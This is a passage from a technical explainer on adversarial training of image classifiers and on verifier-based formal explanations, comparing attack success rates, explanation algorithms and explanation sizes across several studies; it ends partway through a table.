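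One budget isn't enough to compare the networks, because the ranking of two of them reverses between budgets of 0.012 and 0.04. At 0.012, a perfect search succeeds on 7% of the first network's training images and none of the second's. At 0.04, it succeeds on 34% of the first's and 51% of the second's.

The effect of training depends on the budget in much the same way. Suppose, as an illustration, that critical ε is log-normal with median m and spread σ on the logarithmic scale. Then

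$$F(\varepsilon) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take m = 0.06 and σ = 0.6, which are similar to the values for some of the 12 networks, and suppose that training doubles the critical ε of every input. Real training doesn't act so evenly, but the simple case is enough to show the problem.

| Budget | Success rate before | Success rate after | Fall in percentage points |
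|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 12.4% | 1.0% | 11.4 |
| 0.06 | 50.0% | 12.4% | 37.6 |
| 0.12 | 87.6% | 50.0% | 37.6 |
| 0.24 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.4 |
| 0.48 | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 1.0 |

At a budget of 0.06, training removes three quarters of the successes. At 0.24, the success rate for the same two networks falls by 11 points, and someone who tested only there might call the training weak. The rate also falls by 11 points at 0.03, but that leaves it at a twelfth of what it was. It therefore helps to report the rates before and after training at several budgets, rather than only a difference or a ratio at one.

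### Perturbing half the training images

Wu and colleagues' half-perturbed training allows a before-and-after comparison at a single perturbation budget, 0.05. They measured the share of ε-robust images in samples of 300 correctly classified images per network. They used both ordinary test images and images that PGD had already perturbed to fool a different MNIST network.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
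|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 93.76% | 92.85% |
| ε-robust share of the correctly classified test images | 4% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy on images perturbed against another network | 23.66% | 82.66% |
| ε-robust share of the correctly classified perturbed images | 0% | 6.7% |

The share of unperturbed images that the verifier did not prove robust fell from 96% to 47.7%, while accuracy fell by less than one point. With 300 images, sampling error is about 2 points for the first figure and 6 for the second, so the fall is too large to be due to chance. Multiplying the share proved robust by ordinary accuracy gives a proved robust accuracy of about 3.8% before adversarial training and 48.6% after.

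The 47.7% figure is an upper bound on the success rate of a perfect search, because the procedure counts an image as not robust if the verifier returns "Unknown". The true rate is probably close to this bound, because the network has only 20 ReLU units. These have at most about a million on/off combinations, which a complete verifier can usually handle.

Adversarial training helped much less on images that the networks misclassified. The ε-robust share of these images rose only from 0.3% to 2%, so perturbations within the budget could still change almost all of the adversarially trained network's wrong predictions to another class. This matters for explanation methods because they may also be applied to wrong predictions.

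Wu and colleagues don't give the number of PGD steps or the training budget, so it's unclear whether 0.05 is within that budget. They also compare only one network of each kind, and another training run could give a somewhat different share. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures from the same experiment, so this later paper isn't a replication.

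### Why accuracy on perturbed images can mislead

Accuracy on the perturbed images rose to 82.66%, which suggests that most attacks now fail. But the verifier proved only 6.7% of the correctly classified perturbed images robust, so a perfect search starting from those images might succeed on up to 93.3% of them.

The two figures measure different things. Accuracy on a perturbed image requires the adversarially trained network to classify only one point correctly, and that point was chosen using another network's gradients. An ε-robust image has to keep its class at every point in the ball around it, including the points that an attack on this network would find.

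The ball also has a different centre for perturbed images, because it surrounds a digit that an attack has already pushed towards another class instead of the original digit. A further change of 0.05 may then be enough to cross the boundary, even though the first change was not. This probably explains much of the gap between 52.3% and 6.7%, since the network is the same in both cases.

Networks also differ in which inputs are easy to attack, so attacking one network with another's adversarial examples is a weak search. Bosman and colleagues ranked the test images by critical ε on each of 12 networks. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. The adversarial examples that the verifier found for an image also differed between networks and could lead to different wrong classes. An accuracy of 82.66% on transferred examples therefore doesn't imply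 that a search aimed at the trained network would fail 82.66% of the time.

### Training with a small budget

Adversarial training can also be modest because its budget is small. Bosman and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network after ordinary training and after PGD training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. Their accuracy figures give the following success rates for PGD on the images that each network classifies correctly.

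| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Success rate at 0.2 | Success rate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.6% | 89.0% | 100% |
| PGD with budget 0.1 | 99.2% | 59.1% | 99.5% |
| PGD with budget 0.3 | 98.8% | 2.9% | 5.9% |

The middle row shows how modest training performs beyond the budget it was trained with, since both test budgets exceed 0.1. It lowers the success rate by 30 points at twice the training budget, but by almost nothing at three times. Training with a budget of 0.3 keeps the success rate below 6% at both test budgets. Neither kind of adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy on this easy dataset.

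The verifier's results alone don't show whether training at 0.1 raised the average critical ε. The average budget at which the verifier could prove a test image safe rose only from 0.127 to 0.133, but there was also a wider gap between the largest budget it proved safe and the smallest at which it found a counterexample. Adding the average gap puts the average critical ε between 0.127 and 0.143 for the ordinary network, and between 0.133 and 0.186 for the network trained at 0.1, so the ranges overlap. For the network trained at 0.3, the range is 0.288 to 0.324, a clear improvement.

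Adversarial training often lowers an attack's success rate but leaves more inputs undecided, which makes it less certain what a perfect search would find. On a small fully connected MNIST network, the number of verifier queries that timed out rose from 3 after ordinary training to 178 after PGD training and 209 after one-step training.

### Training with a single step

One-step training takes less compute than PGD training because it computes only one attack gradient for each batch. Bosman and colleagues used it to train two fully connected MNIST networks with a budget of 0.2, starting the step from a random point near the image. They also trained both architectures using PGD with a budget of 0.3. The table again shows PGD's success rate on correctly classified images.

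| Network and training | Ordinary accuracy | Success rate at 0.2 | Success rate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, ordinary | 93.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Larger network, one step at 0.2 | 97.8% | 33.8% | 84.3% |
| Larger network, PGD at 0.3 | 78.2% | 13.0% | 19.2% |
| Smaller network, ordinary | 75.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller network, one step at 0.2 | 91.0% | 51.2% | 91.1% |
| Smaller network, PGD at 0.3 | 80.2% | 22.3% | 35.3% |

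When the test budget matched the training budget of 0.2, one-step adversarial training cut the success rate by half for the smaller network and by two thirds for the larger one. Most of this reduction disappeared when the test budget rose to 0.3, so a study that trains at 0.2 and searches at 0.3 would still find adversarial examples for most inputs.

The verifier confirmed this improvement, so masked gradients can't explain it. After one-step training, the average budget that the verifier proved safe rose from 0.073 to 0.223 for the larger network and from 0.031 to 0.174 for the smaller one. The average gap between that budget and a counterexample was only 0.003.

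Some inputs stayed fragile even after strong training. With PGD training at 0.3, the verifier could prove test images safe up to an average budget of 0.290 for the larger network and 0.268 for the smaller one. But each network had a test image that the verifier could prove safe only up to 0.007. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a search at a very small budget will occasionally succeed.

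The comparison with ordinary training isn't perfectly controlled. The ordinary networks came already trained from earlier work, while Bosman and colleagues tuned the settings for the adversarially trained ones. The smaller network's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 91.0% after one-step training, which suggests that the original training was poor. Some of the gain in robustness may also come from better settings.

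### Photographs and traffic signs

MNIST is unusually easy, since most pixels are close to black or white and a change of 0.1 rarely hides a digit. On colour photographs, adversarial training lowers accuracy more and leaves more adversarial examples even at much smaller budgets. The next table covers ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR10 and a convolutional network on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. Bosman and colleagues used a training budget of 8/255 for all the adversarially trained versions.

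| Network and training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Success rate at 4/255 | Success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 88.4% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR10, one step | 66.8% | 41.1% | 19.8% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR10, PGD | 71.1% | 42.2% | 20.4% | 40.6% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 95.7% | 5.3% | 77.3% | 94.5% |
| GTSRB, one step | 88.5% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 52.0% |
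| GTSRB, PGD | 72.4% | 39.8% | 23.9% | 45.0% |

The success rates for the adversarially trained networks roughly double between 4/255 and 8/255. Even at the full training budget, PGD finds adversarial examples for only about 40% of the images that the CIFAR10 networks classify correctly. But PGD training also lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points on CIFAR10 and 23 points on GTSRB.

For these networks, the choice of denominator can change which training method looks better. On GTSRB at 8/255, one-step training gives the higher robust accuracy, 42.5% against 39.8%, but also the higher success rate, 52.0% against 45.0%. Robust accuracy is more useful to someone deploying a classifier, but the success rate is closer to what matters for studying explanations of the network's own predictions, because it measures how often a search around such a prediction finds an adversarial example.

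The success rates in the table are only lower bounds because they come from PGD alone. Upper bounds are scarce for photographs. On a fully connected CIFAR10 network, the verifier resolved none of its queries for 30% of the test images after ordinary training, 51% after one-step training, and 62% after PGD training.

The figures are also below the best robustness that anyone has achieved. The ResNet-18's robust accuracy of 42.2% is slightly below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, and RobustBench lists more robust CIFAR10 networks. The small networks are still a more relevant comparison for modest training, because the leading entries use large networks and strong training.

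### Very small budgets

Adversarial training may hardly help when the perturbation budget is tiny. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) tested FGSM on several ImageNet classifiers, two of which had one-step adversarial training, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each lost. The adversarially trained networks did much better at budgets between 0.2 and 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. At a budget of 0.2, though, every network lost between 10 and 25 points, and one ordinary network, NASNet-A, lost fewer than the two adversarially trained ones. This suggests that any benefit at that budget was small, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because NASNet-A has a different architecture and was the most accurate network in the study.

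Cubuk and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear approximation. Let Δ be the logit margin of an input, and let g be the rate at which the attack shrinks the margin as the budget grows. For a small budget,

$$\text{critical } \varepsilon \approx \frac{\Delta}{g}$$

Now replace g with its average over the data, $\bar g$. The attack then succeeds at budget ε on the inputs whose margin is at most $\bar g\,\varepsilon$. Some inputs always have two leading logits that are almost equal, so the density of margins near zero is a positive number c. This gives

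$$F(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\bar g\,\varepsilon$$

Adversarial training can reduce the line's slope by lowering c or $\bar g$, but the success rate still starts to rise as soon as the budget is above zero. This roughly matches measurements on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, where adversarial error under FGSM and PGD grew in proportion to ε raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.3. Adversarially trained networks followed a similar curve.

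The straight line and the log-normal curve can't both be right at very small budgets. Under a log-normal distribution, F shrinks towards zero faster than any power of ε, so attacks with tiny budgets would almost never succeed. The samples of about 100 MNIST images are too small to show which is right, because at a budget where 1% of inputs have adversarial examples, a sample that size contains only about one such input.

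An attacker who has to submit an image file gains little from a change of 0.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, because saving the file with whole-number pixel values removes it. An explanation method that treats pixel values as continuous can still encounter changes this small when its budget is very small.

### When training fails to help

Robust accuracy can even get worse if there is little training data. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, start from the inequality

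$$\text{robust error} \le \text{ordinary error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

where susceptibility is the share of inputs whose prediction an attack can change, whether or not the prediction was correct. Adversarial training is supposed to lower susceptibility. If it raises ordinary error by more, the network as a whole becomes less robust.

They proved that this happens in a linear two-class problem. One feature carries the signal and equals r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. All the other features are random noise, and there are fewer training examples than noise features. The attack changes only the signal feature, by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ during training. Training against it amounts to fitting examples whose signal has shrunk from r/2 to $r/2 - \varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$. With so few examples, the noise features can separate the training data by chance, so the classifier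 starts to rely on them instead. The ratio of its weight on the signal to its weight on the noise is

$$\frac{r - 2\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}}{2\gamma}$$

where γ is the margin that the noise features provide on the training data. In one simulation, r was 12 and the training budget was 4.5. The numerator falls from 12 to 3, so relative to the noise the classifier gives the signal a quarter of the weight it had after ordinary training. In this setting, robust error rises steadily with the training budget.

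Experiments on images showed the same effect for attacks that hide part of the object. Adversarial training against a 2 × 2-pixel black mask gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR10, but a lower one on larger subsets. Clarysse and colleagues also studied motion blur and poor lighting on photographs of birds. These attacks all remove information about the correct class, and the results don't show that training against small $\ell_\infty$ changes also raises robust error.

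In the linear problem, susceptibility fell as the training budget grew, so a search that compares outcomes with the classifier's own prediction would succeed less often. A researcher studying explanations who looked only at that success rate would see an improvement, even though the classifier had come to rely more on noise.

Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist FGSM's perturbations but not PGD's. This did not happen to the one-step networks in the tables above. PGD succeeded on only 38.5% of the correctly classified CIFAR10 images at the training budget, about as many as after PGD training. Checking a few batches with PGD during training can reveal the problem and takes little compute.

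Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, finds that adding certified training to adversarial training can prevent catastrophic overfitting in specific settings. A certified loss covers the whole perturbation ball, so the network can't reduce it by classifying a single point correctly.

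## How is a formal explanation computed from repeated searches?

The searches described so far could change every feature of an input at once. A formal explanation comes from running such a search many times around one input, holding a different set of features fixed each time. If no adversarial example exists while certain features stay fixed, those features are enough to guarantee the prediction within the budget. The search has to be a verifier, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. We assume for now that the verifier always reaches a correct answer.

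### Sufficient sets and sets that can change the prediction

The definitions come from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*. Let F = {1, …, n} be the set of features and κ(x) the class that the network predicts for x. A set of features S is sufficient at budget ε if

$$\forall x' :\; \big(\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \;\wedge\; x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i\in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x')=\kappa(x)$$

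In words, every input in the ε-ball that agrees with x on the features in S gets the same class as x. A formal explanation is a minimal sufficient set, so freeing any one of its features would break the guarantee. (Huang and Marques-Silva call it a distance-restricted abductive explanation.)

A set of features Y can change the prediction at budget ε if

$$\exists x' :\; \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \;\wedge\; x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i\notin Y \;\wedge\; \kappa(x')\ne\kappa(x)$$

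This means the ball contains an adversarial example that differs from x only on features in Y. A contrastive explanation is a minimal such set Y.

A set of features S is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside S cannot change the prediction. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it, because fixing more features only removes points from the search. If changing the features in a set can change the prediction, this remains true when more features are added to the set.

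Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the definitions with a classifier that predicts class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the budget is 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the features. Moving x₁ to 0 changes the class, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. If x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ can rise from 2 to at most 3, which is below the limit of 4, so the class cannot change and {1} is also a formal explanation.

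### Why each kind of explanation hits the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any of its members would stop it from being a hitting set. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the formal explanations of an input are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

A set S of fixed features is sufficient exactly when it is a hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each of them. If S contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, then all of that explanation's features are free, and changing them can produce an adversarial example, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, there is an adversarial example that changes only free features. Those features include a contrastive explanation, so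 S isn't a hitting set. The formal explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, and so they are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

Changing the features in a set Y can change the prediction exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient to guarantee the prediction, which means that they don't include any complete formal explanation. Equivalently, Y shares at least one feature with every formal explanation.

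For an ε-robust input, the empty set is sufficient. It is also the only formal explanation, because every other set contains it and so can't be minimal. The input has no contrastive explanations, since changing features within ε can't change the prediction. (Izza and Marques-Silva list the empty set as the contrastive explanation, but changing no features can't change a prediction.) Conversely, an input whose formal explanation is empty must be ε-robust.

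### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find one formal explanation is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time.

1. Fix all the features at their original values.
2. Free the next feature in some chosen order.
3. Search for an adversarial example within the budget, changing only the free features.
4. If one exists, fix the feature again for good. If none exists, leave it free.
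5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had a turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

In *VeriX*, Wu and colleagues give an example with nine pixels. The verifier proves that pixels 1, 2 and 3 can be free together. Freeing pixel 4 as well allows an adversarial example, so pixel 4 stays fixed, and the same happens with pixel 5. Pixels 6 and 7 can also be freed, pixel 8 can't, and pixel 9 can. After nine searches, the explanation is {4, 5, 8}.

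The result is sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only after proving that this allows no adversarial example. It is also minimal, although the algorithm never revisits a fixed feature. Pixel 4 stayed fixed because freeing it together with pixels 1, 2 and 3 allowed an adversarial example. At the end, pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 are free, so freeing pixel 4 would allow the same adversarial example.

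Huang and Marques-Silva set three conditions for the search tool. It must let chosen features be held fixed, report only genuine adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. If the tool sometimes times out, treating each timeout as an adversarial example keeps the explanation sufficient, but it may not be minimal. The method accesses the network only through these searches, so any improvement in verifiers speeds it up directly.

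The algorithm can be reversed to find a contrastive explanation. The reversed version starts with every feature free and tries to fix them one at a time, leaving a feature fixed if an adversarial example still exists without changing it. It must first search with every feature free to check that an adversarial example exists. Otherwise, on an ε-robust input, the loop would free every feature again and return the full set, even though changing those features within ε can't change the prediction.

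### A linear example

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and three features. Its logit margin is a weighted sum of the features with weights of size 3, 2 and 1, and the input has a margin of 0.45. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, a search can move each free feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin. Freeing a set B is therefore safe when

$$0.1 \sum_{i\in B} |w_i| < 0.45$$

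and the deletion algorithm needs only this sum to decide each step.

| Order | Free features | Possible loss of margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | {3} | 0.1 | Leave 3 free |
| | {3, 2} | 0.3 | Leave 2 free |
| | {3, 2, 1} | 0.6 | Fix 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | {1} | 0.3 | Leave 1 free |
| | {1, 2} | 0.5 | Fix 2 |
| | {1, 3} | 0.4 | Leave 3 free |

The first order gives the explanation {1} and the second gives {2}. Both are correct. The only sets that can overcome the margin are {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, so {1, 2} is the only contrastive explanation, and its minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2}. Feature 3 isn't in any explanation of either kind.

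A classifier with weights 2, 1 and 0.5 and a margin of 0.4 stands for a more robust network. Freeing all three features lowers the margin by at most 0.35, so the input is ε-robust and its only formal explanation is empty. The margin is smaller than before, but the weights have shrunk proportionally more. For a linear classifier, the critical ε under the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the margin divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it has risen from 0.075 to 0.114.

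### How the order changes the explanation

A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one, and testing features in a poor order can give one that is much larger than necessary. It can even make a more robust classifier appear to need more features. Suppose the weights are 3, 1 and 1, the budget is again 0.1 and the order is 1, 2, 3. With a margin of 0.25, feature 1 can't be free, but features 2 and 3 can, so the explanation is {1}. With a margin of 0.35, feature 1 can be free, but this uses 0.3 of the margin and leaves 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 required to free either of the others. The explanation is then {2, 3}, although the higher margin makes the input harder to attack. Testing features 2 and 3 first gives {1} in both cases.

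In a linear model with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, freeing the features with the smallest absolute weights first always gives the smallest possible explanation, because it frees the most features before their combined effect can exceed the margin. No such order is guaranteed for a deep network, since the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. Finding the smallest explanation for certain may require comparing exponentially many minimal ones, so researchers use orders that tend to produce small explanations.

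In *VeriX*, Wu and colleagues change each pixel on its own, either setting it to zero or reversing its brightness, and measure how far the network's confidence falls. They then process the pixels from least to most sensitive. On MNIST, explanations averaged 180.6 pixels with this order and 294.2 with random orders.

That ranking ignores the budget, because setting a pixel to zero may change it by much more than ε. Wu and colleagues' later *Better Verified Explanations* instead computes a lower bound on the predicted class's logit when one pixel varies by up to ε and the rest stay fixed. Pixels with the highest lower bounds come first in the order, because changing them lowers the logit least. For a fully connected network on traffic signs, this order cut the average explanation from 529.4 pixels to 333.6.

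Both rankings come from the network, so adversarial training can change the resulting order as well as which adversarial examples exist. If the explanation becomes shorter after training, some of the difference may be due to a better order.

### Binary search and QuickXplain

Running one search per feature takes a lot of computation for images. An MNIST digit needs 784 searches, each with up to nine verifier queries, one for each of the other digits. Wu and colleagues reduce the number of queries by starting with the class that has the second-highest logit, since an adversarial example, if one exists, is likely to be assigned to that class. Once the verifier finds an example, it doesn't need to check the remaining classes.

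The binary search version can also reduce the number of searches, because many neighbouring features in the order may be safe to free together. It splits the ordered list in half and tries to free the whole first half at once. If this is safe, those features need no further searches. If not, the algorithm splits that half again and works through the pieces, then moves on to the second half.

Freeing features in batches gives the same explanation as freeing them one at a time. If it is safe to free a whole batch, it is also safe to free any part of it, so each feature in the batch would have passed its own test. If freeing the batch isn't safe, the recursion finds the features responsible, in the original order.

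In the first linear example, the order 3, 2, 1 now takes two searches instead of three. One search frees features 3 and 2 together, and the other shows that feature 1 must stay fixed. The order 1, 2, 3 takes four searches, because the attempt to free features 1 and 2 together fails and the algorithm then tests them separately.

Huang and Marques-Silva adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding small sets of conflicting constraints, to this problem. In Wu and colleagues' version, if the first half of the feature list isn't safe to free, the algorithm tries the second half before looking inside the first. If the second half is safe, it frees those features and then returns to the first half. If neither half is safe, it works through both in turn. Later features can therefore be freed before earlier ones, which sometimes changes the explanation.

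The table gives the number of searches in two extreme cases, with the figures for 784 features in brackets.

| Method | Input is ε-robust | Every feature must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | n (784) | n (784) |
| Binary search | 2 | fewer than 2n (1,568) |
| QuickXplain, Wu and colleagues | ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 (10) | 2(n − 1) (1,566) |
| QuickXplain, Huang and Marques-Silva | 1 | 2n − 1 (1,567) |

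On an ε-robust input, Huang and Marques-Silva's version needs only one search because it begins by freeing all the features. Adding this step to any of the other methods would add one search on inputs that aren't ε-robust. The step is more worthwhile after adversarial training, when more inputs are ε-robust.

Most inputs lie between the extremes, and testing features in batches saves a lot of time when most features can be free. On a convolutional MNIST network, Wu and colleagues' average time per explanation, excluding ε-robust images, fell from 398.9 seconds with one pixel at a time to 46.3 with binary search and 51.5 with QuickXplain. For the fully connected traffic sign network, QuickXplain also shortened the average explanation from 529.4 pixels to 485.0 when the order came from the older sensitivity ranking. With the better ranking, which is based on bounds, the difference was only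 0.2 pixels.

### Finding all the explanations

A single explanation can be misleading if there are many others. For example, someone checking whether a classifier relies on a sensitive feature needs to know if any explanation contains it. Izza and Marques-Silva describe a procedure that uses the hitting-set relation to list every explanation of both kinds.

For the first linear classifier, the search could begin by freeing all the features. This allows an adversarial example, and the mirror-image algorithm shrinks the set of freed features to the contrastive explanation {1, 2}. Every later attempt must therefore fix feature 1 or feature 2. Fixing only feature 1 is safe, which gives the formal explanation {1}, so later attempts must free feature 1. Fixing only feature 2 is also safe, which gives {2}, so later attempts must free feature 2 as well. No attempt can free both features and still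 fix one of them, so the list of explanations is complete.

A feature appears in some formal explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation. A complete list of either kind therefore shows whether a feature is relevant at the chosen budget. However, the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a complete list is often infeasible to compute for images.

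### Explanations with and without a budget

Earlier formal explanations had no budget, so the free features could take any value in their range and the guarantee covered the entire input space. This is a special case of the definition above, because a budget of n in the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many features change, lets every feature take any value in its range.

When the free features can change without limit, the explanation for Huang and Marques-Silva's three-feature classifier must fix all three features, since a large enough x₂ or x₃ can change the class on its own. With an $\ell_1$ budget, the explanation is empty for budgets up to 0.5, {1} for budgets above 0.5 and up to 2, and {1, 2, 3} for larger budgets. The explanations for the two linear classifiers follow a similar sequence as the $\ell_\infty$ budget grows.

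| Budget | Weights 3, 2, 1, margin 0.45 | Weights 2, 1, 0.5, margin 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | empty | empty |
| 0.1 | {1} or {2} | empty |
| 0.12 | {1} or {2, 3} | {1} or {2} or {3} |
| 0.18 | {1, 2} or {1, 3} | {1} or {2, 3} |
| 0.25 | {1, 2} | {1} |
| 0.5 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| No limit | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The first classifier at a budget of 0.12 has the same explanations as the second at 0.18. Readers therefore need to know the budget to interpret a formal explanation, and a comparison of two networks should use the same budget for both.

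A set of features that is sufficient at a large budget is also sufficient at a smaller one, so every formal explanation at the large budget contains one for the smaller budget. The smallest explanation therefore never shrinks as the budget increases. The number of formal explanations can fall, although Huang and Marques-Silva claim that it never does. The second classifier has three explanations at 0.12, two at 0.18 and one at 0.25. Their paper contains a similar case with two features. At a small budget, the class changes only if both features change, so the formal explanations are {1} and {2}. At a larger budget, a change to either feature is enough, so the only formal explanation is {1, 2}.

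The main practical reason for using a budget is that it reduces computation. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes this as giving up global validity in exchange for explanations that existing robustness tools can compute. Methods without a budget had handled networks with a few tens of ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva used budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 to compute explanations for 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, although these networks have only five input features. The larger budget took longer because the verifier had to cover more of the input space.

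A budget also excludes many unrealistic inputs. Without one, a single strange combination of pixel values can force a feature into the explanation, even if no camera would produce that image. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism and points to a different remedy: learning constraints on what inputs can look like and searching only among those that satisfy them. This keeps the guarantee broad but makes it depend on having the right constraints.

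Choosing the budget is a separate problem, because the explanation changes with it. For one MNIST image of a "0" in *VeriX*, every pixel could be free at a budget of 1%, so the explanation was empty. Fewer and fewer pixels could be free as the budget rose to 5%, 10% and 100%. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest budget at which it is still free, so that users can see how the explanation changes and choose a budget that suits their application.

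### The objection that the guarantee is only local

A formal explanation's guarantee covers only inputs inside the ball. In the three-feature example, {1} is a formal explanation at an $\ell_1$ budget of 1, but x₁ = 1 doesn't guarantee class 1 for inputs farther away. The input (1, 3, 2) has the same x₁ as the original but lies at a distance of 3, and the classifier puts it in class 0 because x₂ + x₃ is 5.

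Izza and Marques-Silva criticise robustness testing because some inputs always lie too close to a decision boundary to be robust, which makes the concern more general. They also checked 13 image classifiers with binarised activations, meaning that each unit has only two possible outputs. For every network, a solver found two inputs that differed in a single feature and received different classes, taking under three minutes on average. The solver could choose any inputs, so these pairs needn't resemble real photographs or digits. However small the positive budget, an input close enough to a boundary has a non-empty formal explanation, even if all the tested inputs have empty ones.

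A formal explanation is a claim about only one input and one budget, and a complete verifier can determine whether that claim is true. Fragile inputs elsewhere don't make it false.

This supports the explanation's correctness, but not every use of it. The explanation gives an exact answer to someone who wants to know why a network classified a particular image as a "2" and which small changes could have altered the result. A rule that also applies to other images requires an explanation without a budget, or with a budget large enough to include those images, and for a deep network either may take too much computation.

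## What does adversarial training do to formal explanations?

Adversarial training shortens formal explanations and makes many of them empty. The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers count empty explanations. Explanations also shrink when the network becomes less sensitive to every feature, so even a large effect doesn't show that the network has come to rely on more relevant features.

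### Explanation sizes before and after training

The main evidence comes from the small MNIST network that Wu and colleagues trained with half of the images perturbed. For each group in the table below, they sampled 300 images, computed explanations at a budget of 0.05, and averaged the number of pixels per explanation, leaving out ε-robust images because their explanations are empty.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fall |
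|---|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly classified | 177.20 | 128.22 | 27.64% |
| Original, misclassified | 398.85 | 311.14 | 22.0% |
| Perturbed, correctly classified | 466.30 | 298.57 | 36.0% |
| Perturbed, misclassified | 562.07 | 536.41 | 4.6% |

Explanations became shorter in every group, though only slightly for perturbed images that the network got wrong. Sampling error probably can't explain the drop of 49 pixels in the first row. When Durand computed explanations for a similar MNIST network at the same budget, their sizes had a standard deviation of 73 pixels. If the standard deviation is the same here, the sampling error on the drop is about 15 pixels.

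Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches the network which pixels carry the key information and which are open to trivial changes, so it can reach a correct decision from fewer pixels. In the 2024 version of their paper, they called the result expected for this reason. In the 2026 version, they say only that the result suggests this explanation, and the weaker wording fits the evidence better.

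### Counting the empty explanations

Because the ε-robust share of the correctly classified original images rose from 4% to 52.3%, the two averages in the first row cover about 288 images and 143 images. Counting every empty explanation as zero pixels gives

$$\frac{288 \times 177.20}{300} \approx 170 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{143 \times 128.22}{300} \approx 61$$

which is a fall of 64% instead of 28%. For correctly classified perturbed images, the same change raises the fall from 36% to 40%. It makes little difference for misclassified images, since at most 2% of their explanations are empty.

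The average explanation size can reasonably be reported with or without empty explanations. Including them gives the number of pixels that must stay fixed on a typical image, counting images where none must. Excluding them gives the size of the explanation a user sees when there is something to show, but this average can move in the wrong direction because adversarial training changes which images it covers.

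Suppose five images have explanations of 40, 80, 120, 200 and 300 pixels before adversarial training, and 0, 0, 80, 170 and 270 pixels after it. Every explanation shrinks, but the average over non-empty explanations rises from 148 to 173 pixels because the two shortest become empty and are no longer counted. The average over all five falls to 104.

A poster on an earlier run of the experiment illustrates how much the convention may matter. *Verified Explanations of Misclassified and Adversarial Inputs* (Li, 2023) reports that the average for correctly classified original images fell by 75%, from 177.97 pixels to 44.68. This group has many empty explanations, and its average after adversarial training is the only one that differs greatly from the later figure. The other three are within about 10%. We would expect this if Li counted empty explanations as zero, but the poster doesn't state its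 convention.

The two runs also differ in how common empty explanations are. Li found that 84 of 100 test images were ε-robust after adversarial training, compared with 52.3% in the other run, although the two networks had the same reported accuracies. Sampling error is too small to account for this, so the runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the choice of images or the verifier's settings.

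### A paired comparison

Comparing the same images in both networks would avoid the problem of averages that cover different images. The steps would be as follows.

1. Choose a set of images that both networks classify correctly.
2. Run the same verifier on both networks with the same budget and time limit, and sort the images by whether each network has an adversarial example.
3. For images with an adversarial example in both networks, subtract the explanation size before training from the size after it.
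4. Report the average difference, together with the number of explanations that became empty and the number that stopped being empty.

If Wu and colleagues used the same 300 images for both networks, between 131 and 143 of them had an adversarial example in both. Their published averages aren't enough to work out how much the explanations of those images shrank, because that also depends on the original length of the explanations that became empty.

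If all 143 images with adversarial examples after training also had them before, then 145 explanations became empty. The table shows the result of the paired comparison under three assumptions about those 145.

| Earlier average of the 145 that became empty | Earlier average of the other 143 | Paired fall for the 143 |
|---|---|---|
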